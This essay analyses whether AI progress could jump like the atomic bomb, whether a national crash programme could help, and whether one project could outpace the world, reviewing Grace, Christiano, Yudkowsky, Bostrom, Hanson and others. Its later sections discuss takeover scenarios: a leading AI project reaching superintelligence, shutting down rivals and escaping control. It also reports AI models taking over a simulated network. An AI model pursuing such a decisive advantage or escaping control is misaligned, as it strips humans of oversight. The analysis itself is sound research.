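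The difference came from the energy source. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms, while fission splits the nucleus, which holds far more energy. Grace's *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) lists TNT at 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in its table, at 142. The next source up is the decay of tritium, the weakest nuclear source listed, at more than 580,000. Uranium holds about 80 million. The Nagasaki bomb released only about one four-thousandth of the energy that the same weight of uranium could have given, but that was still thousands of times as much as the same weight of TNT releases.

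A better energy source doesn't always produce a jump. Grace mentions that the first jet-powered cars to beat the land speed record were only a little faster than the piston-engined cars before them, and that jet-powered cars then kept getting faster. In this second essay she treats critical mass as a lesser cause of the bomb's jump in power, since it may have ruled out weak atomic bombs. A commenter replied that weak ones are possible, and named the Davy Crockett, an American weapon with the force of about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still hundreds of times as powerful as TNT for its weight. The jump therefore seems to come almost entirely from the difference in energy between nuclear and chemical explosives.

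AI would have a comparable gap only if there were two ways of building it, and even a crude version of the second were far better than the best version of the first. In 2015, Grace saw no obvious candidate for the second method, and it is still hard to name one. Developers can make a model slightly larger, train it slightly longer, or add a new technique to an old design, and get a slightly better model.

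The most promising recent candidate for a sudden advance is probably training models to reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. Progress sped up around that time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that this time doubled about every seven months over six years, and closer to every four months in the data since 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found in late 2025 that the best models' score had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Both speed-ups began before o1 came out, so the new training cannot be the whole explanation. The trend also grew steeper without a visible break, which is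 more like the jet engine than the atomic bomb.

This is only weak evidence that no such gap exists. A physicist in 1937 who listed every known source of explosive energy would have found no gap worth worrying about, because fission had not yet been discovered.

### How often technologies jump

If nobody can inspect the possible gaps directly, researchers can look at the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, as they had for explosives.

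Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, but many of these trends were so irregular that a jump meant little. Only 12 had a jump that equaled at least a century of progress and clearly stood out from the earlier trend. Ten events caused all of these larger jumps, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the transatlantic telegraph, a ceramic superconductor and the atomic bomb.

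AI Impacts treats the figure of 12 out of 38, or 32 per cent, as a loose upper limit, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. Many of the trends also ran for centuries, and on average a trend had one such jump per thousand years. A reply from AI Impacts to the essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* adds that broad categories inflate these rates. Robotics, for example, contains many technologies, so a jump in one of them is weak evidence about how likely any particular one is to jump.

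The study also gives some support to Grace's idea that progress is smoother on measures people care about. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. None occurred in the trends that came closer to measuring how well the product did its job, although there were only six of these.

Two of the ten jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, which would hardly have counted as a jump. But planes couldn't fly that far until 1919, after 16 years of getting faster, and the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the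 fastest liner. Likewise, a ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean at all, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Anyone following rockets could have predicted it.

"Years of earlier progress" is a poor measure of jumps in AI, though, because AI improves so fast. Suppose METR's task length jumped overnight by the same factor as explosives did in 1945. An agent that could manage one-hour tasks on Monday would manage tasks of about 2,430 hours on Tuesday, which is more than a year of full-time work. That is about six and a half years of progress if task length doubles every seven months, and less than four if it doubles every four months. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, so it would not list this as a discontinuity. A low base rate for century-sized jumps is therefore less reassuring than it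 looks, because in AI even a two-year jump could change a great deal.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's case for gradual progress relies more on competition than on base rates. If someone can build an impressive machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive one last year, and it would already have been useful. With many people trying to make money from AI, few easy improvements should remain. By the time an AI can transform the world, weaker ones should already have changed it substantially.

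Yudkowsky replies that important inventions often have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers succeeded by building the first plane that could fly at all, rather than by adding wingspan to a failed one. He says the same of the Hiroshima bomb, which came from a new idea that scientists developed until it worked. A year before Bitcoin, no digital currency used 95 per cent of its ideas and handled 10 per cent of its transactions. His favourite example is human evolution. By his account, brains roughly quadrupled in size between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with unremarkable results, and quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who built cities and nuclear reactors.

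Christiano responds to the last example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, are actively looking for such improvements. He similarly argues that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, was a sudden advance because too few people had worked on computer Go to make the intermediate improvements. He expected fewer such surprises once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

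The atomic bomb fits this explanation better than Yudkowsky's use of the example suggests. Physicists did not know about fission until the end of 1938, so they had not spent decades making poor atomic bombs. AI researchers have been working for seventy years, and with a great deal of money since about 2020. They have surely overlooked some ideas, but any large one must have been missed by many more people than fission was.

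The two men had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on. Alexander reports that they finally bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils. Yudkowsky gave an early AI win somewhat higher odds than Christiano did, and Alexander advised readers to move a little towards Yudkowsky's view if it happened. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. A small move towards Yudkowsky seems right, because progress was faster than Christiano had expected. But a Google DeepMind system had missed gold by only one point the year before, a clear case of a slightly worse version coming first.

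### Three abrupt results

Several AI results from 2025 and 2026 look much more like Yudkowsky's picture. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs as a benchmark. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

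The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

The sharpest change came on a cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed. In those runs, no defenders fought back, and the model had some extra access that the testers had given it by mistake.

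On the first two tests, weaker versions came first. Epoch recorded 31 per cent on Tier 4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, about halfway through the rise in scores. Anthropic's table for the Remote Labor Index lists two slightly older models at about 21 per cent. On the cyber range, the reported models either never succeeded or always did.

That may have more to do with the test than with the models. To take over a network, an attacker has to complete a long series of steps, and the score counts only full success. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an attack takes 30 steps, that one failure ends it, and that each new model fails at a given step half as often as the last:

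| Model | Failure rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 4 | 0.1% |
| Second | 10% | 9 | 4% |
| Third | 5% | 15 | 21% |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 21 | 47% |
| Fifth | 1.25% | 25 | 69% |

The reliability of these invented models improves at a constant rate, and the number of steps they complete climbs fairly evenly. Yet the first two would almost never take over the network, and the fifth would usually succeed. Testing each model only a few times exaggerates the contrast. Given five attempts, the third model would fail all of them almost a third of the time, and testers might well report that it could not do the task. Real agents can try again after a mistake, so the true curve will differ, but on any long task scored pass or fail at the end, steady improvement in reliability produces a sharp rise in the success rate.

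Scores on a mathematics benchmark can jump for a related reason. Each problem is pass or fail, and if the problems are all about equally hard, a model that becomes able to solve one will soon solve most of the others. METR's measure avoids this by using tasks that range from very short to very long. Each task is still pass or fail, but models become able to do them at different times, so the total rises smoothly. The Epoch index smooths its trend further by averaging over many tests. The design of the tests therefore partly explains why both trends are smooth, and it also partly explains why progress on the cyber range looks abrupt.

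Yudkowsky considers this kind of smoothness irrelevant. He argues that there may always be some quantity that rose steadily, but nobody knows beforehand which point on it corresponds to an ability that matters. The argument began when Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models mostly followed the existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could tell from the trend at which value a toy would turn into a useful tool. Similarly, an attacker's failure rate per step could fall steadily without the owner of a network knowing when an attack would succeed.

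Christiano asked Yudkowsky to name a measure that does matter, such as money earned or jobs done, and said he would predict gradual progress on that too. The Remote Labor Index is close to such a measure, since it uses work that clients paid for. Scores on it rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months, with an intermediate result of about 21 per cent. As Christiano expected, a weaker version came first, but it was only months older, so whether this progress counts as gradual depends on how much time one needs to respond.

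The cyber results followed a similar timetable. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's smaller, weakly defended network. Anyone who saw that as a warning had less than eight months before the institute reported that two models had beaten its hardest network.

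## When a crash programme could finish the work

The argument that one project could build advanced AI first rests on the premise that, at some point, the remaining work will be engineering that money can buy. The atomic bomb reached that point by about 1942. Levin and Maas argue that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its output on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, a hundred times the share it later spent, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody knew about fission yet, so nobody could have said what to buy. By 1942, physicists could split the task into separate problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosive charges, that large teams could work on at the same time.

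Levin and Maas use "surface area" for how easily researchers can divide a problem into parts and work on them at the same time. A problem with a small surface area needs a chain of theoretical breakthroughs from a few exceptional people, and hiring thousands more researchers does little to speed it up. As the surface area grows, extra funding speeds up the work more. AI is on the "runway" once its surface area is large enough that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could finish the work within a few years.

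Levin and Maas expect governments to react suddenly even if the surface area grows slowly. A government that thinks no amount of money would produce AGI soon loses little by cooperating with its rivals. Once it thinks a sprint would succeed, it has to assume its rivals think so too, and it may start at once even if it isn't sure.

Governments can also start too early. In 1983 DARPA, the American military's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $100 million a year for a decade on what people would now call AGI. Its planned products included a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. According to Levin and Maas, DARPA had only a primitive idea of what general intelligence would require and wrongly believed that AGI was on the runway.

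In 1985, a bigger budget would not have helped an AI project much. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, could do about 2 billion a second, so it would have needed more than 300 million years. A hundred of them would still have needed more than three million years. Levin and Maas think it is worth studying when a crash programme could finish the work, even if nine out of ten such programmes start too early, because the tenth might succeed.

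### A large project or one last idea

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI was most likely still approaching a runway. Researchers might have to make several basic discoveries about intelligence before anyone could draw up a plan. But they allowed that AI might already be on the runway without anyone noticing. In that case, existing methods would need only more data, more compute and larger models for a successor to GPT-3, perhaps GPT-5 or GPT-12, to reach human level.

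There might also be no stage at which a crash programme would help. AGI could depend on one last idea, cheap to put into practice, that suddenly makes existing machines and programs far more capable. Nobody would know what to spend a huge budget on until someone had the idea, and putting it into practice wouldn't require one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes much the same possibility, in which scientists around the world spend decades developing the necessary methods in public, and then a small group, or even one person, supplies the missing piece and puts everything together.

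The Wright brothers are a better model for a small team trying to build AGI than the Manhattan Project is. Frisch and Peierls were a small team with a brilliant idea, but building the bomb took the plants at Oak Ridge and 125,000 people. The bomb is evidence that a very large project can surprise the world once the main idea is known, but it is almost no evidence about whether a small one can.

The two possibilities also call for different responses. A government can start a large project and look for the data centres and budgets of rival projects, but it can't order a small team to have the right idea, and it would have trouble finding a rival's team that had.

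Levin and Maas consider this last-idea scenario unlikely because the most comparable precedents all needed large-scale engineering. They list the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the Human Genome Project and two giant physics experiments. This is weak evidence, since the list includes only famous megaprojects, which are large by definition. AI's history is more mixed. Eight researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and published it in 2017. The idea was cheap to develop and had enormous effects, but these took years to appear and required developers to spend far more on compute.

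A similar idea could have faster effects now, because many more chips are already running. But large companies own most of those chips. A small team would have to rent them, build on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), or make do with very little compute.

### Signs of a runway

Levin and Maas suggested six signs that AI was nearing a runway. Some are much easier to see in 2026 than they were in 2020:

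| Sign | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers can list sub-problems that would add up to AGI once solved | Mostly absent: they can list weaknesses, but nobody knows whether the list is complete |
| They can predict how much progress a given amount of compute, data or training will buy | Partly present: average performance is fairly predictable, but particular abilities are not |
| Progress depends more on capital than on scarce talent | Largely present, though companies still compete fiercely for researchers |
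| Researchers can try several ways around an obstacle at once | Largely present: they can enlarge a model, train it to reason, or give it longer to answer |
| Experiments give results quickly | Mixed: small tests are quick, but the largest training runs take months |
| Companies and governments behave as if a sprint would work | Strongly present among companies, less so among governments |

The last sign, spending, has changed the most. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Levin and Maas reasoned that if any laboratory could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach, one of those companies would be spending far more on it. Spending has since risen so much that, by that test, AI has reached the "runway", the point at which a crash programme could finish the work.

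The test is weaker than it looks, though, because a company can make money from models that fall well short of AGI, whereas nobody could have sold an unfinished atomic bomb. High spending shows that investors expect better models to be profitable, and they could be right even if AGI is not close.

Critics have doubted that making models larger would keep improving them. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, written before GPT-5 came out, predicted that the next generation of large models would disappoint, and questioned whether AGI would need data centres costing $100 billion or more. Some later progress came from training models to reason instead of just making them larger. But that training also needs compute, so it gave companies another reason to buy chips.

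The most serious gap is the missing list of sub-problems. In 1942 Groves could estimate, however badly, how much uranium he needed. An AI developer can usually predict that ten times as much compute will produce a better model, but not how many more tenfold increases AGI would require. Money clearly buys progress in 2026, but a government funding a crash programme would not know how much more progress it needed.

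### Five differences from the bomb

In 2019, Martin and Halina listed five differences between AI and the Manhattan Project. The bomb's builders started from well-understood science and had a clearly defined problem. Refugees from Europe had joined a young generation of American physicists, and the war put nearly all the relevant experts to work on one goal. The project had unprecedented funding, and its builders feared a Nazi bomb.

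The difference in funding between AI and the Manhattan Project has disappeared. Martin and Halina thought that worldwide investment in AI over several decades might match the Manhattan Project's $30 billion, but would not be concentrated on one project. The largest cloud companies now spend that much in less than two months.

Researchers still have no settled theory of intelligence, but this has mattered less than Martin and Halina expected. They warned that a crash programme would be a much riskier investment if its scientific principles were unknown or changing. Companies invested anyway because they could see that models improved with scale, even though they did not fully understand why. The science behind the bomb was not fully settled at the start either, since implosion required a good deal of new insight after 1942.

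An AGI project would still have a less clearly defined goal than the Manhattan Project did. After the first atomic test, everyone at the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded, but AI researchers have no comparable test. The best models solve nearly all the problems on a research-level mathematics benchmark, yet fail at more than half of the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index. A project that aimed for a target score on one of these measures might reach it without having built AGI.

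AI experts also still work for competing companies, and Martin and Halina doubted that a peacetime government could gather them in a remote laboratory under strict secrecy. American fears about China are roughly equivalent to the earlier fear of an enemy bomb, but they have not made the companies merge, and the United States and China are not at war.

Martin and Halina did find one strong similarity, in who decided how the bomb was used. In 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and warned of an arms race. The government used it anyway. Martin and Halina expect AI researchers to have just as little say over how states use their work.

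They preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid. Private companies built the first electrical systems piecemeal, people disagreed about who should control them, and the systems needed regulation before they could work on a large scale. The comparison fits the way AI spreads through the economy better than the way companies build the strongest models, because a frontier developer needs something close to its own record-breaking power station, which no household needed.

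### How much a government could add

In 2020 Levin and Maas estimated that a Manhattan-scale effort would cost about $80 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of American output. They expected this to be more than the private sector could effectively afford. GPT-3, that year's most surprising model, had cost an estimated $12 million to train.

Five years later, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres planned to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in one year, most of it for AI, according to *America's Superintelligence Project*. That is about 1 per cent of American output, or two and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The comparison overstates the companies' effort a little, since they divide the money among rival projects and use many of the chips to serve customers. But Levin and Maas were plainly wrong about who could afford a crash programme.

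This leaves a government with much less to add. In 1942 the United States began to spend more than a hundred times as much on the bomb as it had over the previous three years. A hundredfold increase on $300 billion would be $30 trillion a year, roughly the country's entire output. Even a tenfold increase would take a tenth of that output, about 25 times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

A government could still put the companies' chips to work on one project. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a project could achieve. They assumed it would pool private compute and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at their peaks. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 per cent, now about $122 billion a year, and NASA's whole budget peaked at 0.8 per cent during the Apollo programme,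 now about $244 billion a year.

At the higher figure, three years of spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A second method, which added up the chips American companies were likely to own anyway, gave 3 × 10^29. Berg and Ho settled on about 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027. That would be 10,000 times the compute for GPT-4 and 500 times that for the largest model of mid-2025. The run would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought the government could secure the power by giving the project priority over other users.

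Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, so companies would reach the same size around the end of 2029 without a national project. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project would get there about two years sooner.

Much of that gain would come from pooling. Their $244 billion a year is close to what American companies would spend on AI chips anyway if recent trends continued. They estimate that gathering the existing compute in one organisation would multiply the largest project's resources by four or five, which is worth about a year by itself. The same growth rate gives a rough idea of what extra money could do, if it bought chips at current prices:

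| Measure | Increase in compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Add $122 billion a year to $300 billion | 1.4 times | 3 months |
| Add $244 billion a year to $300 billion | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| Pool the companies' compute | 4 to 5 times | 12 to 14 months |
| Pool it and add $244 billion a year | 7 to 9 times | 17 to 19 months |

A government's power to make companies work together therefore matters more than its money. A year and a half could matter a great deal, because the length of task that AI agents can complete would grow more than twentyfold in that time if it keeps doubling every four months. But a crash programme would still change much less than it did in 1942, when almost nobody else was trying to build a bomb on an industrial scale.

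The estimates may also be too optimistic. A buyer this large would push up the price of chips, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply just when the government was most eager to start. Developers also have to run smaller experiments before each large training run, and money can't remove all of that delay. Berg and Ho give the example of GPT-4.5, which took longer and needed more people than its developers had expected. During the 100-day training run, the project would also have to take most of the country's AI chips away from paying customers.

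### Proposals for a national project

The best-known proposal, in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, does involve pooling the leading laboratories. He expected them to merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location "by late 26/27/28". The government would not have to formally nationalise them. It might set up a joint venture with AI and cloud companies, or work with them as it does with defence contractors such as Boeing. He wanted strict secrecy about the methods and the finished models, with constant monitoring of the staff, though a trillion-dollar computer cluster would be hard to keep secret.

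By December 2026 the laboratories had not merged. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner's forecast for the project runs to 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong about it.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The Commission asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of other defence orders. Groves had relied on a similar priority for his materials. But the recommendation doesn't mention secrecy or a single team, and several companies could receive contracts while competing with one another.

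Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI went much further in *America's Superintelligence Project*. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, they proposed that the Department of Energy supervise one national project while private companies did the technical work. Most of the experts they consulted doubted that the government could run such a fast-moving project from day to day. The project would cost significantly more than $300 billion a year, too much for the government to pay alone, so private investors would help fund it in return for a share of the profits. Of the proposals, this one comes closest to the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. It calls for data centres in remote areas, vetted staff, and operations to delay China's work.

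The government's own initiatives have been much looser. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission through an executive order that compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into a shared platform for AI-assisted research. The mission has security rules, but it aims to speed up many sciences through many institutions and does not put the country's AI developers on one team. SCSP's *AI-for-Science* similarly calls a proposed research platform a new Manhattan Project, but also praises America's open system of universities, laboratories and companies.

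In October 2026, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate the government's work on AI, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), but Trump did not say what powers it would have. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Nobody has announced a laboratory or a research team for it.

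### Whether AI is more like electricity

In *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, Maxwell Tabarrok accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises but denies that they lead to a national project. Electricity, steel and computing were also essential to military power, yet governments remained customers for them. Keeping a bomber's design secret is enough to protect it, even if everyone knows how to generate the electricity its factory uses. He expects AI to work the same way, with the model as a widely available raw material to which the military secretly adds its own data and tools.

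Tabarrok found support for this in Aschenbrenner's examples. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent, but it solved 14 to 23 per cent inside Devin, another company's program that let it work as an agent. Much of the value came from what that company had added.

A commenter replied that the comparison with nuclear weapons still works, because uranium enrichment is the one hard step in making a bomb that others can monitor. Training the largest models may be a similar bottleneck. A government that controlled the largest computing clusters would control much of what followed, whereas nobody could have controlled electricity by guarding a few generators.

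So far the American government has mostly behaved as Tabarrok expected. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to supply their systems for the military's classified networks. But his distinction between raw material and weapon has become harder to make, because the GPT-6 models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network are general-purpose, not military. The government has also sought a kind of access that ordinary customers seldom request. A month after those agreements, Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators access to new models 30 days before release, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports.

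### The case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) objects that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about their own survival. Such an advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a rival that saw it coming might attack before the project finished. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so the advantage would also require rapid progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge would have as much power over their own country as over its rivals.

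Aschenbrenner also worries about that concentration of power, but he sees it as a reason for a government project. He argues that without one, the head of a private company might be able to overthrow the government. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project built quickly and in secret would escape democratic oversight too.

They also disagree with Levin and Maas about what states would do on the runway. Levin and Maas expect a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it could trust its rival to do the same. They illustrate it with payoffs like these for one state:

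| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the state can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. It should hold back if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which is only 2 in the table. If that value were 9, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence and avoid a war will put the value much higher than Katzke and Futerman do.

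They give their own example in which racing makes sense. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead if the United States stops. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it will go ahead. An agreement with China would change that decision only if it brought the 20 per cent chance below 10.

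The Harrises doubt that any agreement could do so soon. They write that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they point to Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles. Chips with tamper-proof monitoring might let each side check on the other, but the Harrises thought this technology was years away. They also argue that a longer American lead would allow more time to solve the problem of control, though they say the United States has no real lead until it can stop China from stealing its models.

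Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verifying an agreement, partly because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems less likely in 2026. The companies that train the strongest models also sell them to the public, and the same chips can do both jobs, so inspectors would have to find out both where a data centre was and what it was computing.

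## Whether one project could outpace the rest of the world

A crash programme gives its owner a lasting advantage only if nobody else finishes soon afterwards. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the usual gap between the first project and the second with the likely length of a takeoff. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the first project will complete its takeoff before the second begins its own, and will then have no competitor at its level.

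### Bostrom's gaps

Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
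| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

A two-week takeoff would be shorter than all six gaps, a one-year takeoff shorter than three of them, and a ten-year takeoff shorter than none. Bostrom concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several would probably go through a slow one at the same time, and that a takeoff lasting months or a few years could involve either one project or several.

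The gap between the first group to develop a technology and the next used to be much longer. China was the only producer of silk for more than two thousand years. Bostrom thinks mathematical ideas, which need no new factories, may be a closer comparison for AI. Academics discovered two of the central methods of modern encryption in 1976 and 1978, and it later came out that British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s.

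AI has more serious competitors than the Cold War races did, which should reduce the winner's lead, but the lead shrinks slowly as competitors are added. Suppose projects work independently and their finishing dates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year. With two projects, the winner finishes about 14 months ahead of the runner-up on average. The average lead is 8 months with five projects, a little over 6 with ten, and still more than 4 with a hundred. Real projects watch and copy one another, so their finishing dates would be closer together than in this example.

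A lead can also be decisive when two projects go through takeoff at the same time. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach superintelligence. When the leader reaches superintelligence, a rival that started six months later is still three months short of the crossover, and the leader can shut it down.

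The example assumes that the rival stays six months behind. Grace points out that before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leader's AI comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Bostrom accepts that imitation usually helps followers catch up, but he thinks it may stop helping a follower that has fallen too far behind to understand what the leader is doing.

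### Hanson's objection

Hanson objects that no single project could get far enough ahead. He made this argument most fully in 2014, after reading Bostrom's book. To Hanson, "intelligence" just means being good at many mental tasks on average. Human brains manage this with a large collection of specialised parts, and he expected computers to do the same. Programmers have been building such parts for seventy years. A team that improves one usually sells the result, which pays for the team's next project and lets everyone else use the improvement.

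Hanson could not see how one project could improve its AI faster than everyone else combined, as it would have to do to take over the world. Better software helps people write better software, but people outside the project would benefit from this too. The project could keep its improvements to itself, but then it would lose the income from selling them. An AI that was much better than the world at inventing things in general would need better versions of thousands of parts, and Hanson thought this was far more than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another.

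Hanson thinks superintelligence will be like industry, which no one person could have made because it took thousands of inventions and thousands of workplaces. He compared Bostrom's picture to a mistake that someone might have made in the year 1000. If this person knew that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it had something to do with iron and coal, they might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry at his anvil and carrying it into the town square to make everybody surrender.

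He made an exception for computer copies of human brains. An almost-working copy is nearly useless, so the first working one could bring a sudden gain.

Hanson had made a similar argument in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools. It keeps the best ones secret until it can enter almost any industry and undercut everyone in it. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

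Hanson thought the nearest thing to a real UberTool was the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in one presentation. They were years ahead of everyone else. But the tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more big ideas would have saved it, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

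### Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what lets one competitor pull away from the others. Hanson listed unequal resources, prizes that go to whoever gets them first, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. He also listed things that keep competitors close together, such as leaks, shared standards and a need for one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought this feedback was strong when human brains evolved, was too weak in Engelbart's laboratory for it to pull away, and would be much stronger in an AI that could redesign itself.

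According to the retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), he also estimated in the debate that about ten insights separated existing AI from human-level AI, and that only one or two of these might be really important. He thought a mind of roughly human ability could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. If so, a small team could have all the hardware it needed and lack only the ideas. AI systems of the time also had such different designs that an improvement to one was of little use to another, so he expected a project's improvements to stay inside the project.

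Both men used human history as evidence. Yudkowsky again credited the design of the human brain with letting humans overtake species that had been evolving useful habits for millions of years longer. Hanson put more weight on accumulated culture. He said that if someone gave a few humans better brains and left them alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them.

### How the debate has aged

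The 2023 retrospective went through the debate for predictions that later events could test:

| Question | Whose prediction looks better |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky's: it was not |
| Would AI come before computer copies of brains? | Yudkowsky's: it looks that way |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson's: they can |
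| Would improvements to one AI help others? | Hanson's: they do |
| Would progress depend more on algorithms than on compute? | Hanson's: compute mattered more |
| Would AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Unclear, perhaps slightly Hanson's |
| Would progress come from a few big ideas or many small ones? | Hanson's, on one reading |

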